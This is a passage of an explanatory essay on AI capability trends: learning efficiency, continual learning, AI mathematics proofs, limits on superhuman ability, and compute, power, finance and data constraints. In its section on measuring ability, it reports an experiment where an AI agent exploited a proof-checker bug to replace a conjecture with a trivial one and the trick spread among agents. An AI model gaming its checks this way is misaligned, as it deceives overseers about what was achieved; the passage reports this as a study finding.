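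A New York University team trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

These experiments show that models can learn grammar and the names of common objects from far less text than today's large models consume. But a BabyLM model still lacks many of a child's abilities, such as planning a trick on her brother or explaining why she is upset. Nobody knows how much of this gap comes from missing data and how much from a worse way of learning.

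### Learning after training ends

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring skills without losing old ones. A new employee does this, making fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first. A language model's parameters, however, normally stay fixed after release. The model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently working from, but it loses what it learned there when the conversation ends unless some software has saved it.

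Further training can teach a model new things, but it tends to overwrite earlier knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 a team at MIT built SEAL, a system that reads a passage, writes its own study material and trains on it. Afterwards the model could answer nearly half of the questions about a passage without seeing it again, compared with about a third before training. As it trained on more passages, it forgot the earlier ones. LifelongAgentBench, a test also from 2025, gave AI agents long series of related tasks with databases and operating systems. Showing an agent the record of its earlier successes helped only a little, because much of the record was irrelevant and it filled up the context.

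The 2026 results are better. A player of ARC-AGI-3 must carry lessons from one level to the next, which ARC Prize counts as continual learning. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact notation it invented for the objects and rules of each game. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it built a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle guards and moving patrols as they appeared. Alexis Fox and co-authors wrote the prize-winning paper of the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that they gave a model a complete history of its game and let it search that history with code.

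All this happens within a game that people finish in about 20 minutes or less. Learning a job takes months, and the evidence on that is less favourable to models. No model has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and METR's time horizons compare models with people new to the work, who would be faster with experience. Much of the disagreement is over whether written notes can substitute for updating a model's parameters. Firms rely on manuals and records, and a model can read a thousand pages in seconds. But it has to reread them for every task, and experienced workers know a good deal that nobody has written down.

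### Creativity

In the Divergent Association Task, a test of creativity, a person names ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and a program scores how far apart their meanings are. A University of Montreal team compared language models with 100,000 people and published the results in January 2026. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants did better, on average, than every model tested. The models were already old when the study was published, and listing unrelated nouns is a weak predictor of who will write a good novel or found a new science.

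Mathematics is a stricter test, because an idea has to work. In 2025 Google DeepMind tried its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

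Earlier in the year, *ARC-AGI-3* had described innovation that changes a field's outlook as "still well outside our reach". One could still hold this view after the proof, since Bernhard Riemann had already posed the question. The ARC Prize organisers now say that models can work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them formally, and they plan a fourth version of the test, which will require new ideas, for early 2027. The distinction is reasonable but not sharp, because hard proofs often need new concepts. The remaining human advantage may lie more in choosing problems and judging which research ideas deserve the effort.

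### Does inefficient learning set a limit?

If enough examples exist, a learner that needs more of them reaches the same skill with more training. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players. Needing so many games did not matter, because the computer could generate as many as it needed.

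Costs can also fall quickly. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $4,500 per task on the first version of ARC in late 2024, and a year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel. Copies of a model also share what it learned in training, while every child has to start from scratch. If a company runs a million copies of Llama 3.1, its training text works out to about 12 million words per copy, fewer than Hart and Risley's lowest estimate for one child. The stock of text is finite, however, so developers cannot keep improving models just by training them on more of it.

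Defenders of scaling also object that a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so a fair comparison would set pretraining against evolution and childhood together. Chollet's formula already accounts for this by counting prior knowledge against the learner, but he thinks the inheritance is small. Natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. The size of the genome supports him, since its three billion letters hold less than a gigabyte, while the training text of Llama 3.1 runs to tens of terabytes. But a good learning method might fit into very little space, and evolution may have found one over its enormous number of trials. In that case, the child's advantage comes from a better learning method, which researchers might also find. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child could still read trillions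 of words.

Spending more money or copying a model does not help when examples are scarce. Suppose only 200 people are known to have a certain disease. A doctor who needs 50 cases can learn to treat it, but a machine that needs 10,000 cannot learn it from patients. Central bankers and generals face a similar shortage, because each crisis or war differs from the last and the results of a decision may take years to appear. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate work only where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly.

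A pretrained model, though, would apply what it had learned about thousands of other diseases to the 200 patients. Training on those trillions of words may have been an inefficient way to learn language but an effective way to become quick at learning other things. The ARC games are evidence for this, since a model that has never seen a game now needs fewer moves than most people to master it. This evidence does not extend to medicine or economic policy, because the games follow fixed rules and immediately show the result of every move. Human experts also learn slowly in fields where feedback is late and unclear, so a machine could surpass them there without learning as efficiently as a child.

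## How far above human ability could machines go?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and consists of cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. None of these limits applies to a computer. If intelligence depends even partly on physical resources, machines could far surpass people, as they already have in chess, Go and, since the autumn of 2026, mathematics. Sceptics answer that ability comes mostly from a mind's surroundings and from accumulated knowledge, or that machines will reach other limits first.

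### What machines gain from more hardware

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, list the advantages of digital systems over biological ones and note that all of them grow with computing power. Speed is the most obvious advantage. A language model that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words in that second, while a person speaks two or three. It can also read several books in seconds.

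A company can also run many copies of a model, because running it takes far less computation than training it. Suppose a model uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and writes 50 tokens a second. One copy then needs 10¹³ operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could in theory run a million copies, though in practice the number would be lower. Each new copy can start work immediately, while a human expert needs 20 years or more of education.

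Machines also hold more in memory. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years, and the training text of Llama 3.1 was more than 3,000 times as long. People can keep about four unrelated items in mind at once, while several models accept a million tokens of context. Those models still make mistakes on very long tasks.

Copies of a machine learning model can learn from each other's experience much faster than people can. A thousand people who practise for a day get one day's practice each, plus whatever they manage to tell each other. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while a fast link in a data centre carries 400 billion, though the bits are not equally valuable. Copies of one model can also pool the changes that training makes to their parameters, which brains cannot do. AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million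 practice games in three days this way.

The last advantage is size. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains, and its owner could devote all of it to a single system. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra size can bring much more ability. But chimpanzees also lack language and schools, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from size.

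These figures all measure resources, and ability may not rise in proportion. A thousand copies help a lot with a job that splits into a thousand parts, such as checking a large program for bugs, but they help little when each step has to wait for the one before it or for the result of an experiment.

### How the brain compares with a chip

Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The method he trusts most estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal,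 matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts, so his estimates translate as follows:

| Operations a second needed | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
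| 10¹³ | one hundredth of a chip | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

At the central estimate the brain uses 35 times less energy than the chip for the same work. Physics allows both to do much better. Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) applies to the brain, states that erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy:

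E = kT ln 2

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 chip uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 240 million times as much. An ordinary multiplication circuit erases many bits, perhaps a thousand, so the possible improvement is about 240,000-fold. Engineers will not achieve all of it, because fast and reliable circuits need more than the minimum energy. The principle also limits the brain, whose 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This is one of Joe Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that a machine would need more than 10²¹ operations a second to match the brain, although he does not consider the argument airtight.

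Hardware with the brain's raw computing power is probably already on sale, but that does not make it intelligent. Carlsmith stresses that someone still has to create the right software, and that a machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Estimates of the brain's computing power also do not show what a system with a hundred times as much could do.

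### Where machines already outdo the best people

Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997 and the best Go players since 2016, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. In mathematics the change took a few months. As late as August 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes were answers to questions left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). That month Claude tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that the model found a smaller new result along the way.

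On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and OpenAI's proof describes a flow, driven by an outside force, that breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI also had the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, within 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the same work would take people 132,800 hours, assuming 166 pages, 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times that for a page of research. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it people would need 6,640 hours. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians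 had been working towards one since 2024.

OpenAI followed on 6 October with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Of the 372 results, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

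Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) judges AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, after the systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens within a few months. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples, so the models are doing more than searching for them.

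In all these fields a computer can tell good answers from bad ones. The rules of Go determine who has won, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and AlphaFold learned from a large archive of protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Machines can therefore practise many times, and their failures do little harm. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried, which is an excellent result in mathematics but would be unacceptable in surgery. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

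When results are easy to check, a machine can also get ahead of human understanding. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects mathematicians or other AI systems to find uses once they understand the new ideas.

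### The case for a low ceiling

François Chollet, who wrote a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, objects in a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that the idea relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. It treats intelligence as something a brain or program has by itself, whereas Chollet thinks it arises from brain, body and environment together. In the essay, he gives the example of a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive for long. Most people with an extremely high IQ never make a great discovery, because discovery also takes the right problem at the right time.

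Much of what a clever person can do also comes from outside the brain, from language, mathematics, books and instruments. Someone born with Newton's brain 12,000 years ago would not have worked out the law of gravitation. If this is right, improving a machine's "brain" would soon stop helping, and its ability would rise only as fast as the civilisation around it advances.

Machines, however, inherit that civilisation by training on its written record. A million copies that share tools, notes and results could also build a culture of their own. Chollet's argument is therefore much stronger against a single machine improving itself in isolation than against a large population of machines at work in the world. It still applies wherever knowledge comes from slow experiments. A thousand brilliant machines studying ageing in mice would have to wait two or three years for the mice to grow old.

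Genewein and colleagues describe a related obstacle, the abstraction barrier, and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn concepts such as force and causality from people, who derived them from the physical world. Models may be able to recombine these concepts but not form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science in that text from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity. No single person in 1600 could have done so either, so the thought experiment may show only that new concepts take many people and many experiments.

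The October proofs offer some evidence. In the solutions to two unrelated problems, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He called both solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Models can evidently apply a known idea to problems where nobody had thought to use it. It is harder to tell whether they invent concepts, especially when nobody can read the longest proofs.

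### Kinds of ceiling

Whatever one thinks of Chollet's argument, there must be a ceiling somewhere. Ord distinguishes several, at very different heights.

The highest limit on machine ability is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner could not win at chess with only a king left on the board, would still have to do experiments, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. If errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, instruments a thousand times more accurate add only 20 days to a forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere because errors in small eddies grow much faster, and meteorologists put the limit for forecasts of day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

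Genewein and colleagues use a mathematical model of such a reasoner, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter named AIXI. It gets the highest possible value of this score:

score = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × (average reward on the task)

The sum runs over every task a computer could simulate, and K is the length of the shortest program describing the task, so simple tasks count for more. Intelligence has a maximum under this definition. But no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score, and the theory does not show how close a real machine could come to the maximum.

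Limited resources set a lower ceiling. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilisation confined to the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and it could reach others only slowly. The limit for a particular type of hardware is lower still, since the best possible silicon chip may be far less energy-efficient than Landauer's principle permits. Each type of algorithm has a similar limit. A language model uses billions of operations to write one digit of a sum that a pocket calculator does with a few thousand switches, so even the best neural network may use its computing power inefficiently.

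Missing data can also limit a machine's ability. Surgeons learn by touch how much force a tissue will bear, and little of this knowledge is written down. Ord adds that progress may stall before reaching any of these limits because of weaknesses in the initial system. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of perfect rationality, and two explosions could end at different levels.

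We can infer little from these ceilings about which particular feats machines could achieve. Playing perfect chess would take an impossibly large search, as Genewein and colleagues note, yet programs play superbly with approximate methods. They conclude that nobody can yet say whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

### Routes and obstacles beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as able as the median person at most mental tasks. They set a demanding standard for ASI (artificial superintelligence), which should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-organised experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should finish perhaps ten times sooner. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time.

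One possible route past human ability is further scaling, though it is unclear how much ability each increase will bring. Extra computing power alone does little to improve a crude search, even in chess, so systems also need better ways to decide what to try. Another route is a new paradigm, such as a different kind of network or hardware, which is nearly impossible to forecast.

The third route is organisation. Many human-level systems could form something like a company or a market, and an AI chief executive could talk directly to every employee, without layers of managers. Human groups gain much of their strength from their members' different skills, and it is an open question whether near-identical copies would gain as much from working together. If they do, millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, might be enough for superintelligence, even if no single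 system were a genius.

The last route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues compare to human evolution. AI systems can rewrite their own designs, as if editing their genes. They can leave behind proofs, tools and data for their successors, as humans do through culture. They can also specialise, which frees resources for further growth.

Besides the abstraction barrier, they name six things that could slow or stop progress. Good training data may run out. The cost in money, chips and energy may grow too fast. Large neural networks trained in the present way may not be enough. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries are used up, though they are fairly optimistic about this obstacle. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but a company with capable AI researchers could start 18 times as many copies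 within hours. Governments or the public may force a slowdown, for example after a serious accident. Finally, developers may lose the ability to measure improvement.

### Why the height is hard to measure

Even in chess, the size of a machine's lead depends on the scale. The Elo system rates players so that a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win:

odds of A beating B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B)/400)

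A chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves linearly by rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year and tenfold in eight years. The best programs have ratings of about 3,600 and the highest human rating ever is 2,882, although the two rating lists are only loosely comparable. On those figures, the best programs are 25 per cent better than the best human by rating and about 60 times better by odds. Ord argues that measures of general ability also depend on the choice of scale, so two people looking at the same systems can disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

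A measure of ability can also become infinite while the ability itself stays finite. Suppose a machine improves from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises a hundredfold, but the success rate only goes from 99 to 99.99 per cent. If the mistakes stop altogether, the average becomes infinite and the success rate reaches 100 per cent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. A system with an infinite horizon would be completely reliable on the kind of computer work that METR tests, however long the task. It might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples, and another system might do harder work with less computation.

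Above the human level, developers also have no human answers to compare against. Automated tests can take their place, but a strong system may find flaws in the tests before it finds the intended solution. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the others protested, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Open scientific problems are a better test because solving them takes general ability and they will not run out, but results come slowly and irregularly.

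## How long can computing power and data keep growing?

Most of the progress described so far came from companies using more computing power and text every year. Some sceptics accept that machines could in principle far surpass people, but expect chips, electricity, money or data to run short first, whether or not AI systems help with the research. They have a good argument, because training compute for the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, mobile phone use only doubled each year at its peak, and solar power grew 1.5-fold a year during its boom in the 2000s.

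### Training runs are outgrowing the stock of chips

Training compute for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies have used more chips at once, switched to better chips and trained for longer. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a company that spends more than about nine months on one run misses the better methods that appear in the meantime. Epoch AI found that run lengths have grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless companies added chips faster.

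The world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year after that.

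Training runs can outgrow the stock of chips only while the leading developers take a larger share of it, which they still have some room to do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20 per cent share would reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Continued fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year.

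### Power, chips and building sites

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
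| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because each step has to wait for the one before it, however many chips a company owns. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would halve the energy per operation, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. American power stations have a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts,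 so getting several gigawatts to one place is a bigger difficulty than the national supply.

Construction has kept up so far. The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a five-gigawatt site would exist by late 2028. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, according to Cottier (2026), *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds that record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

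A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company that needs more capacity next year has to rely on projects already under way, and these can be delayed. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Around the same time, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of planned capacity in the United States and Europe. Microsoft has since raised its spending and still cannot meet its customers' orders, although some investors had taken the abandoned projects as a sign of falling demand.

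The bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Output has still grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Demand exceeds supply, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Better use of existing chips has eased the shortage a little. Over a year, the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

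The 2024 forecast of what is physically possible has held up well. The largest training run of publicly known size produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If that figure tripled every year, which is slower than the recent trend, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Nine months at that rate would total 4 × 10²⁸ operations, a fifth of the 2030 figure.

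The forecast is less useful for predicting how companies use this capacity. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI broke the pattern after its very large GPT-4.5 disappointed. Companies have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers.

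### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, whereas in January analysts expected only about $485 billion (The Next Web, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

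These companies used to pay for data centres with cash from their businesses. Epoch AI calculated in June that investment by the four companies and Oracle was growing 70 per cent a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23 per cent. At those rates, investment would exceed cash around the third quarter. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. The older businesses that fund the investment are also slowing. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day in October after growth in search advertising fell short, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

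More of the money therefore has to come from outside investors. By June 2026, the same five companies had raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Information argues that capital has replaced chips as the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that one gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion. A McKinsey projection of demand for 2030 implies total investment of nearly $7 trillion.

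Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near term. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since supplied nearly all of that sum. The largest loan, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which earns money from the chips, has promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the loan. Most of that portion carries 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5 per cent. Lenders were therefore willing to lend without a guarantee at a higher rate, but most of the money depended on a supplier's guarantee. If demand for AI disappointed, the suppliers would lose sales just as they had to pay out on the guarantees.

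### When spending meets the size of the economy

The most general argument for a slowdown needs no facts about chips or power stations. If spending triples every year, the time it takes to rise a hundredfold is:

t = ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years

The costliest training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*. Suppose such a run costs $500 million. Final training runs are only a small part of a company's research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. If that ratio holds, threefold growth gives:

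| Years from now | One training run | A company's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 4.2 | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| 8.4 | $5 trillion | $50 trillion |

A $50 billion run in 2031 is conceivable, since Amazon already invests more than that every quarter. But by 2035 one company's research would cost more than American GDP, which is about $33 trillion a year. The exact growth rate makes little difference. An older Epoch AI study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated that training costs grow 2.4 times a year, and Epoch AI's recent figure is 3.5. A hundredfold rise takes 5.3 years at the lower rate and 3.7 at the higher.

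Total spending by AI companies will reach the limit sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that figure is quadrupling every year. Another three years at that rate would bring its spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, or 8 per cent of American GDP. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), but at fourfold growth this would last little more than two years.

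Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI argues that compute at the leading companies can keep quadrupling beyond the next few years only if AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility as a loop in which higher output pays for more chips. Without this loop, growth in compute has to slow towards the rate of chip improvement plus the rate of economic growth.

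If spending stayed at a trillion dollars a year, progress would slow but not stop, because companies would still add new chips every year, each generation better than the last. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. At that rate, an increase like the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

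### How much text is left

A pretraining run takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that compute goes furthest when the model reads about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens of text, the best model then has D/20 parameters, and the compute C is:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

The text needed to train a model grows with the square root of the compute used. If compute grows fivefold a year, text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens.

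Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, held about 500 trillion words of unique text, or 670 trillion tokens, and expected this to grow by only half by 2030. Much of this text is spam or machine-made filler. Another Epoch AI team, led by Pablo Villalobos, adjusted for quality and for how often a model can usefully train on the same text, and estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If that figure grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2027 and 670 trillion a year later, both within that range.

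Pictures, video and sound might triple the supply of training data, and private messages and company records would add more if developers could use them. A company can also train a larger model on the same text, though the model gains less from each computing operation. None of this would keep pace for long with a demand for data that more than doubles every year, so pretraining on human text will probably stop growing at its old rate within a few years. Whether this holds back AI depends on how well substitutes for human text work.

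### Synthetic data, practice and paid experts

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. It works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model that solves a certain kind of mathematical problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one correct solution in 100 attempts. A program can pick out the correct solutions, and training on them improves the model's average performance. Without such a check, the model's mistakes also go into the training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of what they had learned.

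Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole tasks, which the model practises in an environment such as a simulated office computer or a buggy program. Results suggest that this can make up for slower growth in pretraining, at least on benchmarks. Since companies introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. But the index consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, where such practice should help most. *Slowdown After 2028* also reports signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities that pretraining had already created. If so, a shortage of text would eventually hold back reasoning models too.

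Good environments are hard to make. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for AI developers, says the work depends on scarce experts and that companies that rush will "just produce slop". AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, much of it from specialists they pay to write problems, solve them or grade answers. They spend tens of billions on compute, so they could still afford far more data.

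Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects this money and better learning methods to solve the problem quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible, and automated researchers might find out how. A model that learned this way could practise in digital environments and would need only a little real-world data to confirm that its skills carried over.

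Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that much of the data does not exist yet. Running a chip factory takes knowledge that its engineers have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, Reed thinks collecting enough material would take months, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use the recordings. Models cannot generate this data themselves, because they would first need to understand the factory. Davidson's argument depends on a learning method that nobody has found, and Reed assumes that automated researchers will not find it soon. The delays Reed describes would spread a rapid rise in ability over several more years but would not prevent it.

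### Better methods or better data?

A fixed stock of text may be enough if algorithms improve quickly. In a 2024 study of language models that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that models learn as much from one token as they previously did from several. If a new method doubles what a model learns from each token, 300 trillion tokens become as useful as 600 trillion were before. On this view, text is unlikely to become a bottleneck while methods keep improving.

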